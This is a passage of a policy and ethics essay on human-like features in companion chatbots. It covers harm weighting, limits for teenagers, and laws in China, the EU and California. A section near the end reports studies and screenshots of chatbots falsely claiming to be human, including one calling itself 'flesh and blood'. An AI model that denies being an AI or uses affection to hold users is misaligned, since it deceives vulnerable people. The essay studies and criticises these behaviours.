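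The comparison with medicine has weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* objects that people often apply the principles of medical ethics as if chatbot users were seeing a clinician. No doctor decides how much they use the chatbot or notices that they are getting worse. Chatbots also change constantly, so a trial might be out of date by the time it ended. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the committee that these changes make chatbots nearly impossible to evaluate.

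Developers also dispute how far the burden should extend. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness app called Ash, told the committee that well-designed products of this kind are low-risk and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Zuckerman disputed the general point, arguing that wellness and treatment overlap because a vulnerable person with a mild problem can quickly reach a crisis. A developer could partly address both concerns by requiring little evidence for a plain greeting and long, independent trials for a chatbot that says it loves the user.

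### Withheld comfort and the choice of baseline

Critics can object that withholding comfort from a lonely person is also a loss. If harms count double, this loss counts twice as much when the developer calls it a harm rather than a missed benefit. The answer then depends on the baseline, which is the situation the developer compares the feature with.

*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* defines harming someone as making them worse off than they would have been without your intervention. In one example, a person buys a drum for a friend but decides to keep it. The friend has missed out, but the buyer doesn't seem to have harmed him. The chapter concludes that people are responsible for a harm only if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it. A lonely person who never receives an affectionate message is in much the same position as the friend. But a company that sells its app as a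 remedy for loneliness may have taken on a duty that the maker of a coding assistant has not.

The problem gets worse once the feature is in use, because the extra weight on harms then counts against removing it. At a weight of 2, adding "I missed you" scores −100,000, so the developer should not release it. If the app already has the message and the developer treats that as the baseline, removing it takes away 200,000 units of comfort, which now count as 400,000 units of harm. Removal also prevents 150,000 units of harm, so it scores −250,000, and the developer should not remove the message either.

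Defenders can reply that a developer who keeps sending the message is still causing the harm, so the right baseline is always the app without it. This baseline restores a consistent answer, but it gives little weight to users who have come to rely on the message. Replacing the message with the milder greeting avoids most of the difficulty, because it loses only 20,000 units of comfort, or 40,000 after doubling, and prevents 120,000 units of harm.

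### Choosing the number

Giving harms extra weight can also count their severity twice. The developer in the example has already valued a crisis at 5,000 times a little comfort. If that figure reflects how terrible and permanent a crisis is, it shouldn't be doubled for the same reason. Defenders can avoid this by using the units only for how bad the crisis is for the person who suffers it, and the weight for other things, such as the lack of consent and the fact that somebody else gets the benefit. To check for double counting, they can imagine a fully informed user who receives both the comfort and the risk. Any reason for extra weight that still applies to that user may already be counted in the units.

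No argument establishes what the weight should be. Ross calls one duty more stringent than another without saying by how much, and examples from philosophy imply conflicting weights. Many people think a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, which would imply a weight below 5 for causing a death. But Philippa Foot describes a judge who could have an innocent man executed to stop a riot from killing five people, and most people who share her view that this is wrong would need a weight above 5. Kamm argues that a moral consideration can matter differently in different contexts. If so, there may be no single correct weight.

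Ross answered a similar complaint by pointing out that people who want to produce the most good must also compare unlike things, such as knowledge and pleasure, and so also rely on an opinion they cannot prove. Counting harms and benefits equally likewise means choosing a weight, in this case 1. A developer can at least publish the weight at which each version stops being worthwhile. For "I missed you" it is 1.33, so even someone who gives harms only 1.5 times as much weight as benefits would reject it. The milder greeting remains worthwhile up to a weight of 6.

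## Ruling out features that could cause severe harm

The third position is that some human-like features are unacceptable no matter how many people they help. Some supporters think ordinary benefits can't justify more than a certain risk of catastrophe. Others think a chatbot's imitation of feeling deceives people, which is wrong whatever the consequences.

### A ceiling on catastrophe

The case for a ceiling on harm begins with a doubt that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh severe harm to a few. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones and is giving Jones painful electric shocks. An immediate rescue would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching, because no viewer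 would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. People who agree will also doubt that 200,000 moments of comfort can make up for ten grave crises, however the developer measures them.

Taken strictly, this reasoning would rule out almost any product with enough users. The philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that most people accept speed limits high enough to cause some deaths, mainly so they can get places sooner. Setting the maximum acceptable risk above zero would allow small risks and rule out larger ones.

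Safety regulators already treat some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Britain's Health and Safety Executive described this approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For the public, it suggested a limit of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. It considered risks below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable, and it expected companies to reduce risks between those two levels as far as they reasonably could.

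Suppose the developer of the invented app sets the ceiling at 5 catastrophic cases per million users and counts every grave crisis as catastrophic. The developer first discards any version above the ceiling, then picks the remaining version with the highest net benefit. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical, more powerful message that gives each of the 200,000 people who enjoy it 10 units of comfort instead of 1.

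| Version | Crises per million users | Net benefit | Ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed you" | 10 | +50,000 | Fails |
| "I missed you", ten times as comforting | 10 | +1,850,000 | Fails |
| Milder greeting | 2 | +150,000 | Passes |

The ceiling doesn't change the original choice, but it rules out the more comforting message. Even if the developer multiplied all harms by 6, that message would still score +1,100,000, while the milder greeting would only break even. Users therefore lose 1.7 million units of net benefit, mainly to spare eight people a crisis. Anyone who finds that unreasonable should prefer a harm weight to a ceiling, at least at this level of risk.

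The figure of 5 is as disputable as any harm weight. The Health and Safety Executive's limit equates to 100 per million, and both greetings would fall well below it, although that limit counts deaths and not every crisis ends in death. Supporters of a stricter ceiling could argue that a railway or a chemical plant provides something hard to replace, whereas an affectionate greeting has a close substitute.

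The developer also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to each feature or to the whole product. Three features that each cause two crises per million users would pass individually, but together they would cause six if their risks add up, so it makes more sense to apply the ceiling to the whole product. A low rate can still mean many crises, since a product with a billion users would cause 2,000 at a rate of two per million. A limit on the total number of crises would prevent this, but it would hold a popular chatbot to a far stricter standard than an obscure one that is just as dangerous to each user.

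To be 95% confident that a feature was below the ceiling, the developer would need a pilot of about 600,000 people with no crises, four times as many as for the earlier comparison of benefits and harms. The milder greeting is below the ceiling, but a pilot that size would still have about a 70% chance of recording at least one crisis. Developers who had to prove safety this way would therefore usually have to abandon the milder greeting too. But if features were allowed until critics proved them dangerous, "I missed you" would probably stay in the app for a long time. Judging whether a feature is below the ceiling therefore has to depend partly on other evidence, such as how similar products have affected people and how the feature is likely to cause harm.

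### Simulated feeling as deception

The argument from deception doesn't depend on an estimate of risk. If a chatbot has no feelings, its "I missed you" is false, and the company is using that falsehood to influence the user's emotions. That would be wrong even if no user ever had a crisis, just as it can be wrong to lie to a friend who never finds out.

*Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that a chatbot can deceive even people who know it is a machine, because fluent conversation suggests a conscious mind. It mentions Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he publicly claimed that one of its chatbots was sentient. The chatbot company Replika also told Reuters that it received messages almost every day from users who believed their companions were sentient. These cases show that some people believe a chatbot is sentient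 despite knowing it is a machine, but they don't show how many people do.

The report lists features that increase the risk, such as realistic voices and faces, opinions, personal anecdotes, and an "um" before an answer. It says companies could remove all of them and "perhaps should". It argues that companies can't excuse these features as a by-product of training, because they already pay contractors to reduce the toxic output that comes from the same training data.

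In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made a similar argument about a much smaller feature, emojis. Véliz argued that chatbots should not use them because people react instinctively to anything that looks like a face, even a crude cartoon. People may feel warmth towards a chatbot's smiley even though nobody is smiling at them. Véliz worried that companies could use this reaction to push people into decisions against their own interests.

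*AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) calls for chatbots that are not human-like by default. Luria thinks it is not enough to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, because most users already know they are not talking to a person and still feel a connection. A companion could support someone without claiming "I also feel that way sometimes", and an assistant could answer without a well-timed "hmm". Luria wants companies to remove these illusions while researchers work out the risks and how to reduce them, which is closer to putting the burden of proof on developers than to a permanent ban.

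In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expected that within two or three years developers would be able to build "seemingly conscious AI" by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory and claims of inner experience. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but feared that many people would come to believe they are and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted developers to avoid giving AI outward signs of consciousness, such as claims to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy. He did not object to AI companions in general, and his reasons concern effects on society more than the wrongness of deceiving individual users.

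Whether a chatbot's "I missed you" deceives people depends on what they believe about AI. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, a category that included ChatGPT. Of these teenagers, 77% knew that AI cannot feel, but nearly a quarter thought it could, and 56% believed that AI companions can genuinely think. Many of them may take an affectionate message more like a line in a play, but for the others it could support a false belief they already hold.

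Supporters of the argument from deception can reply that the instinctive reaction is a problem even without a false belief. But horror films also depend on instinctive reactions, and few people think they wrong their audience. People watch a horror film for the fright, though, and it ends after two hours. A companion chatbot's displays of affection may lead someone to stay longer, reveal more or pay for a subscription, which they didn't necessarily want when they started talking. The argument is strongest when the company uses the user's feelings for its own purposes in this way.

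The two justifications lead to different rules. A smiley that never harmed anyone would stay under the ceiling but fail Véliz's test. Memory and constant availability involve no false statement, so a ban on deception would allow them even if they made many people dependent. A developer can apply a rule against false claims of feeling without running a pilot first, but that rule won't prevent harms that don't depend on a falsehood.

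### Fixed limits for adolescents

The most detailed proposal for exclusion rules concerns teenagers. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, reports on consultations and a two-day workshop that brought together AI companies, child-safety organisations and researchers. They agreed on seven "non-negotiables" for users under 18. Chatbots should not:

- be sexual or romantic, even in role-play
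- encourage over-reliance or claims of exclusivity, such as "only I understand you"
- leave any doubt that they are not human
- agree with everything by default
- give bold answers when they know little about the situation
- handle self-harm or similar disclosures without a clear route to human help
- discourage teenagers from leaving or draw them into habitual use.

The group treated these limits as fixed because the potential harm is high and the benefits are "weak or substitutable". This approach resembles the ceiling, but without a number. The group weighed the benefits once, for a whole class of behaviour, and decided that individual developers should not weigh them again. That is a reasonable way to make a rule, although the rule remains open to revision if someone shows that a benefit is large and hard to get elsewhere.

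Limits are stricter for teenagers because they are still learning how to deal with other people. They learn to repair friendships and change their minds through arguments, embarrassment and rejection, and a chatbot that always agrees takes away some of that practice. Neugnot-Cerioli also cites research in which teenagers with poorer relationships and more stress and anxiety were especially drawn to chatbots that behaved like friends.

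In one workshop exercise, participants wrote different replies to a girl whose best friend got jealous when she talked to other people. All the replies gave the same sensible advice, but in one, the chatbot claimed to have gone through the same thing at her age and asked her to report back so they could plan her next message together. Participants consistently judged that version riskier. The exercise illustrates how a developer can remove the human-like parts of a reply and keep the advice, but it measured the opinions of professionals rather than effects on teenagers. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the workshop does not prove anything about long-term outcomes.

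Participants could not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, whether it may say "I want to help", or whether the same limits should apply to general-purpose assistants that teenagers use in private. Lawmakers have had trouble with the same questions.

### China's rules for emotional companions

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. In *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Duball calls them one of the first comprehensive national policies on problems that companions and chatbots may cause. The measures cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

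Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as exempt. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), these services are exempt only if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. So the rules could arguably cover an AI tutor that a lonely pupil confides in every night.

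The clearest exclusion rule bars companies from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, whatever the benefit and even if their parents agree. For other human-like services, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Companies must also identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

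The rules for adults depend more on how chatbots affect them. Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Read literally, this applies only after the damage has occurred, so it is a weak way to prevent harm. Article 10 also forbids companies to make it their goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. This can apply before the damage occurs, but a company can make people dependent without intending to, and its intentions are hard to prove.

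Adults can still have a virtual partner. If they show signs of excessive dependence, the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI. It must also remind anyone who uses the service for more than two hours straight to watch the time. The Measures encourage companies to develop companionship services for older people. Companies must assess the safety of a human-like service before launching it, but the fines are small, reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences.

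### The European proposal

The European Union is considering a rule that covers more products and defines forbidden features by their likely effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. Galissaire (2026) notes in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that for chatbots, the Commission instead proposed restrictions on how they behave.

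*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring those risks afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on a chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it.

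Article 14 would allow a friendly chatbot if its behaviour was unlikely to make children dependent. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports a broader description of the rule from the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Providers would have to predict the risk of dependence, and Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Article 14 also does not expressly cover training, the source of much human-like behaviour.

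A definition based on likely effects can cover features that lawmakers didn't anticipate, but nobody knows in advance exactly what it forbids. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports one set of rules for companion and general chatbots, but calls for clear definitions and independent verification.

### California and the US Congress

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, relies mostly on safeguards. Operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for human, and they must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law's closest provision to an exclusion rule requires measures to keep companions from producing sexually explicit images for minors.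 The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since considered a bill that would strengthen those protections against sexual material.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at the same time. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence and having sexually explicit conversations. In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim but wrote that the restrictions were so broad they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He also thought that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely.

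The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, disagreed. She said in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it targeted the most harmful characteristics, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that a week after the veto, supporters led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure with much of the same wording. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Common Sense Media then worked with OpenAI on a joint measure, but they stopped after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature.

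In 2026, Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and Bauer-Kahan sponsored a new bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. The Assembly passed it on 31 August and returned it to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). It then still needed the Senate's agreement and the governor's signature.

In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, but committee approval does not make it law. In August, a Senate committee approved another set of child-safety proposals, some of them about chatbots. Law360's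 *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a coming clash with a House-passed package that several senators considered "toothless".

The digital rights group EFF says the earlier version of the GUARD Act could have applied to nearly every AI chatbot or search tool, and that lawmakers narrowed it to AI companions after criticism. EFF still opposes the bill, partly because it would require companies to verify users' ages, which EFF considers a threat to privacy.

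A ban limited to companion chatbots may miss the products that most young people use. In the British survey that McStay describes, 78% of teenage companion users named ChatGPT as a tool they used. Advice was the most common reason for using companions, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex. The UK government plans to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots, but McStay notes that nobody has defined the latter phrase. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating companions from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy. Any legal definition also gives companies a reason to argue about its wording, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have sought rules exempting some of their key products.

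### Why possible harm is too low a bar

The main objection to exclusion rules is that almost any feature could cause severe harm to someone. Somebody in crisis could misread even a plain answer, and fluent language is a strong human-like cue. If the possibility of severe harm were enough to ban a feature, developers would have to ban fluent language too, which would leave no useful chatbots.

AB 1064 shows how this could happen. A general-purpose model can produce so many different replies that a developer could hardly prove it would never encourage self-harm. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan could answer that "foreseeably" excludes remote possibilities and that the bill covered only companion chatbots. But *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, from her office, describes chatbots with human-like features that maintain relationships across conversations, and a general-purpose assistant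 with a friendly manner and a memory might fit that description. Newsom's fear of a near-total ban was therefore plausible, although it depended on how strictly courts read "foreseeably".

Defenders of an exclusion rule can reply that a possibility of harm is not enough to rule out a feature. They can require a known mechanism by which the feature causes severe harm, a meaningful probability that it will do so, and a workable alternative. These conditions would partly address the concern of Ambrose (2026), who argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* against blanket bans and for safeguards that target documented harms.

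In the invented example, "I missed you" meets all three conditions because it makes some users feel guilty about leaving the chatbot, its estimated crisis rate is twice the ceiling, and the milder greeting provides most of the same comfort. Telling a teenager "only I understand you" is an even clearer case, because it gives them a reason to avoid people who could help, and a chatbot can be supportive without saying it.

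Fluent language meets the first condition and possibly the second, but it has no workable alternative, because a chatbot that answered in disconnected keywords would be useless for most purposes. A realistic voice is harder to judge. Most people could read the text instead, but a blind user may depend on speech. The alternative for that user is a plainer voice, so a developer could rule out sighs and giggles but keep speech.

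The condition about alternatives creates a problem for the theory. If a feature is exempt from the ban because nothing else provides its benefit, then benefits matter after all. A defender can accept this and say that the rule ignores the size of the benefit only when an adequate substitute exists. A stricter defender would ban any feature whose risk is above the ceiling, even if people sometimes lose a benefit they cannot get elsewhere. The stricter view fits Scanlon's argument better, since the number of disappointed viewers makes no difference to what the station owes Jones.

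Requiring a known mechanism also means that a feature may harm people in a new way before anyone can rule it out. Defenders can reduce this problem by accepting evidence from psychology and similar products, without waiting for users of the product itself to die. They cannot eliminate the problem, because demanding less evidence brings back the original objection that everything is potentially dangerous.

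### The problem of memory

Memory is the hardest feature to fit into an exclusion rule because it can both contribute to a crisis and help prevent one. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message seems harmless, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of on people. Memory makes this reliance more likely because a chatbot that recalls yesterday's argument or a favourite song seems to know the child.

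Article 14 of the KIDS Act would stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. The Commission says that lasting memory lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one night, a chatbot without that memory might treat a vague remark the next morning as a sign of ordinary tiredness. The proposal makes an exception for memory that is necessary for safety.

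The exception is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds. The danger may be clear only from several conversations taken together, such as one about sleeping badly, one about giving away a guitar and one about a friend who has stopped calling. A system that keeps only obvious disclosures would miss the pattern, but keeping everything in case it matters would create the detailed record that the rule is meant to prevent. Even a short safety record would contain some of the most sensitive information a child can reveal.

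A chatbot that remembered only crises could also teach a lonely child that talking about suicide is the one way to be remembered. To avoid this, the developer could use the safety record to make the chatbot quicker to suggest human help, without having it bring up the crisis the next day as a friend would.

The default ban would also affect harmless uses. If a homework chatbot counted as a general conversational chatbot under the Act, it could not recall that a pupil struggles with fractions. In a version of the app for minors, the milder greeting in the invented example would probably break this rule even though it passes the ceiling, because the chatbot has to remember the interview to ask how it went.

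Neither justification for exclusion rules gives a clear answer about memory. Memory is not deceptive in itself, since the chatbot does have a record of what the user told it, although "I remember" may suggest that it remembers as a person does. Under a ceiling, the developer would have to subtract the crises that memory prevents from those it causes, and nobody has good figures for either. The three conditions are more useful if the developer applies them to particular uses of memory. Bringing up a child's loneliness to keep them in the conversation has a known mechanism of harm and an easy alternative, while remembering that the child struggles with fractions has no obvious route to severe harm.

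China's Measures allow chatbots to remember past conversations and rely more on people to respond to a crisis. Users can delete their chat history, and if someone clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. If an adult knows about the danger that same evening, the user's safety depends less on what the chatbot remembers the next morning. But some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know, and they may stop talking about suicide if they expect the chatbot to alert their parents.

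## Keeping human-like features and relying on safeguards and adult choice

The fourth position is that adults should be free to have a warm, human-like chatbot, and that developers should address the harms with safeguards rather than by reducing the warmth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this position in October 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and could relax most of its restrictions. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT would act like a friend for people who asked for that, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing".

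The same post promised erotica to verified adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). But he also said OpenAI would treat people in a mental health crisis very differently from other users (Storyboard18, 2025, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). The policy therefore depends on recognising those people and telling adults from children.

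### The case for letting adults decide

John Stuart Mill defended this principle in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. He gave the example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If an accident is possible but not certain, he thought a bystander should warn the person and then let them cross, unless they are a child or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

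A lonely adult knows how much an hour of friendly conversation helps on a bad evening and whether anyone else is likely to call, while a developer has to guess. Letting adults choose also eases the worry that features that comfort one user may lead another into crisis, because someone who knowingly turns on an affectionate voice accepts the risk themselves.

Users describe benefits that a plainer product might not give them. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* cites research in which Replika users experienced their companion's love as unconditional, and suggests that people who have suffered emotional neglect can find its constancy restorative. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research showing that socially anxious people find talking to a chatbot more relaxing than talking to a person. Some autistic people who find conversation exhausting may feel the same. Ferrario and colleagues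 mention ethicists who argue that human-like chatbots can support autonomy, help people form an identity or recover from trauma, and include people whom formal interfaces intimidate. A therapist told TechRadar that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful", a remark the article uses as its title.

The loneliest users may have the most to gain. In a large Japanese study, the link between using an AI companion and wellbeing was strongest among people who reported high loneliness, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. This link can't show that the companion made anyone happier, but it gives supporters of human-like features a reason to worry that a ban would hurt these users most. They would rather address the specific harm. For example, if a chatbot makes people feel guilty about leaving, the developer can stop it from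 objecting to goodbyes and let it stay affectionate otherwise.

### Knowing make-believe

Many companion users may be no more deceived than a reader who cries at a novel. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a recent term for this, "dual consciousness", which means knowing that a chatbot cannot care about you while still feeling connected to it. For someone in that state, "I missed you" is part of a fiction they have agreed to. This is a good answer to the argument from deception, at least for adults who hold both thoughts, but it doesn't apply to users who believe the chatbot has feelings, as some of the teenagers in McStay's survey did.

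A companion also differs from a novel because it replies and has no set ending. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts 356 reports from people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Only seven fell into "consensual immersion", the category for people who knowingly start a role-play or companionship and may lose track of what they are talking to. That could mean the problem is rare, although anyone who had become fully convinced would no longer report being unsure.

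*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that lets users step out of a role-play with a chatbot without interrupting those who never ask. A chatbot playing a girlfriend may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role, but it must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. An actor in a play about a fire would likewise have to drop the part if a colleague smelled real smoke and asked whether the theatre was burning.

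### Whether disclosure works

Telling people they are talking to an AI matters most when they could otherwise be fooled, which can easily happen. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that judges in one experiment took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Most real-world confusion seems to happen outside companion apps. Of the 356 reports in *RealityTest*, 277 concerned customer service.

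People who open a chatbot app usually know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed public policy with a chatbot, and only some of them were shown an AI label. Of those who saw no label, 98% still knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not seem to prevent attachment. In an opinion paper summarised in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo cite several studies of people who became strongly attached to companions they knew were machines. Some people confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or tell the whole school, and confiding creates closeness. Reminding them that it isn't human could therefore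 strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it.

The two researchers also fear that reminding isolated people that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone. They warn that, in extreme cases, a reminder that the companion exists outside this reality could encourage someone to try to join it. A young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in their last message. The researchers suggest pausing reminders during some emotional conversations. Their concerns are hypotheses drawn from related research, and they call for studies of when reminders help, but the concerns are still a serious objection to laws that require reminders on a fixed schedule.

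Banks and Li (2026) come closer to testing the effect of disclosure in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*. They told some people that a Replika character called Jackie had a deep mind and emotions, and told others that it had neither. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes. People told that Jackie had a mind and emotions were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with it, but the description made no such difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Denying that a chatbot has a mind may therefore remove only some of its appeal, at least among passers-by meeting an AI companion for the first time.

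These results are compatible with Kleinert's experiment, in which closeness depended on the label. Disclosure can greatly affect someone who would otherwise think a human was writing, but it has much less effect on someone who deliberately downloaded an AI companion.

Telling users a chatbot's purpose may be more useful than telling them what it is. In the experiment on policy discussions, another group learned beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and it persuaded them less. A companion app could explain that its "I missed you" messages are meant to bring people back. However, changing someone's mind about a policy is different from forming a bond with them over months. About a fifth of the group also did not remember the notice by the end of the survey.

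### Chatbots that claim to be human

Truthfully answering a user who asks whether they are talking to an AI is a modest requirement, but many chatbots fail it. Gausen and colleagues tested six models with twenty versions of the question. Most admitted to being an AI almost every time when their instructions only told them to be a helpful assistant. Telling them that they were a 20-year-old called Jane, with no mention of hiding anything, cut the rate to under 50% in most models. An order never to say they were AI cut it to below 1.5%. When the instructions also included a rule to always disclose, the rate under that order was still below 25%.

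*RealityTest* used questions from real people to test 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion. When asked directly whether the chatbot was an AI, the models answered truthfully between 8% and 92% of the time. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 13% and its GPT-5.1 scored 86%, so developers can probably improve this through training. But the wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model, and only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked whether the chatbot was married, or suggested a video call. A rule that applies only to direct questions would leave those people without an answer.

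In November 2026, several companion chatbots were still claiming to be human. Andelka Phillips, a legal scholar at the University of Leicester, asked a number of chatbots whether they were human and published their replies in *The Ticker Tape*. A time-travelling character on Character.AI said yes, a chatbot on Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood", and one on Nomi said it definitely thought it was human. Another Nastia chatbot described itself as "not quite human", and Pi said it was an AI.

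A handful of screenshots cannot show how often this happens, and some of the replies are harmless. One of the Character.AI chatbots was playing Oscar Wilde, and few users will conclude that Wilde is alive. The Nastia chatbot's "flesh and blood" reply is worse, because the user had just asked it to tell her if it was human. The make-believe defence depends on users being able to step out of the fiction by asking, and an app that answers this way removes that option. A label on the screen only partly solves the problem. In January 2026, Character.AI's chat window had one that read "This is A.I.", but Gausen and colleagues remark on how small the type was, and a character in the same window may still insist otherwise.

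### Age checks, breaks and help in a crisis

OpenAI's plan for erotica shows how much this position depends on age checks. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI uses AI to estimate users' ages instead of checking everyone's identity documents. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would have been classified as adults. OpenAI could make the system stricter, but it would then classify more adults as minors. The company said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit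 chats and emotional attachment, and in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Identifying a user as a minor helps only if the version for minors is safer. Since August 2026, OpenAI has moved anyone it believes to be under 18 into a separate version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this version avoids romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. But when Common Sense Media tested it, the group found little change from the previous ChatGPT on three things parents would expect: warning them if their child was in trouble, not acting as the child's friend, and helping with homework without simply doing it. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the group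 rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, so a test by a neutral body would be welcome, but this result is still a reason not to trust a safeguard just because a company has announced it.

Break reminders, which California and China already require, are meant to interrupt sessions that last for hours, but they may target the wrong pattern of use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday. Over four weeks, people became sadder about the conversations ending, even though their sessions were too short to trigger either law's reminder.

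Referral in a crisis has a better rationale, since it targets the severe harm and leaves everyone else's conversations alone. The chatbot looks for signs of danger, drops any role it is playing and directs the user to a helpline or another person. It has to distinguish a character's despair from the user's own, which is difficult in a story they have been writing together for weeks. The Common Sense Media test is discouraging here too, because parental alerts depend on the same ability to notice danger. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about reminders, abruptly announcing that it is only a program could make matters worse, and the chatbot would do better to stay kind while it directs the user to help.

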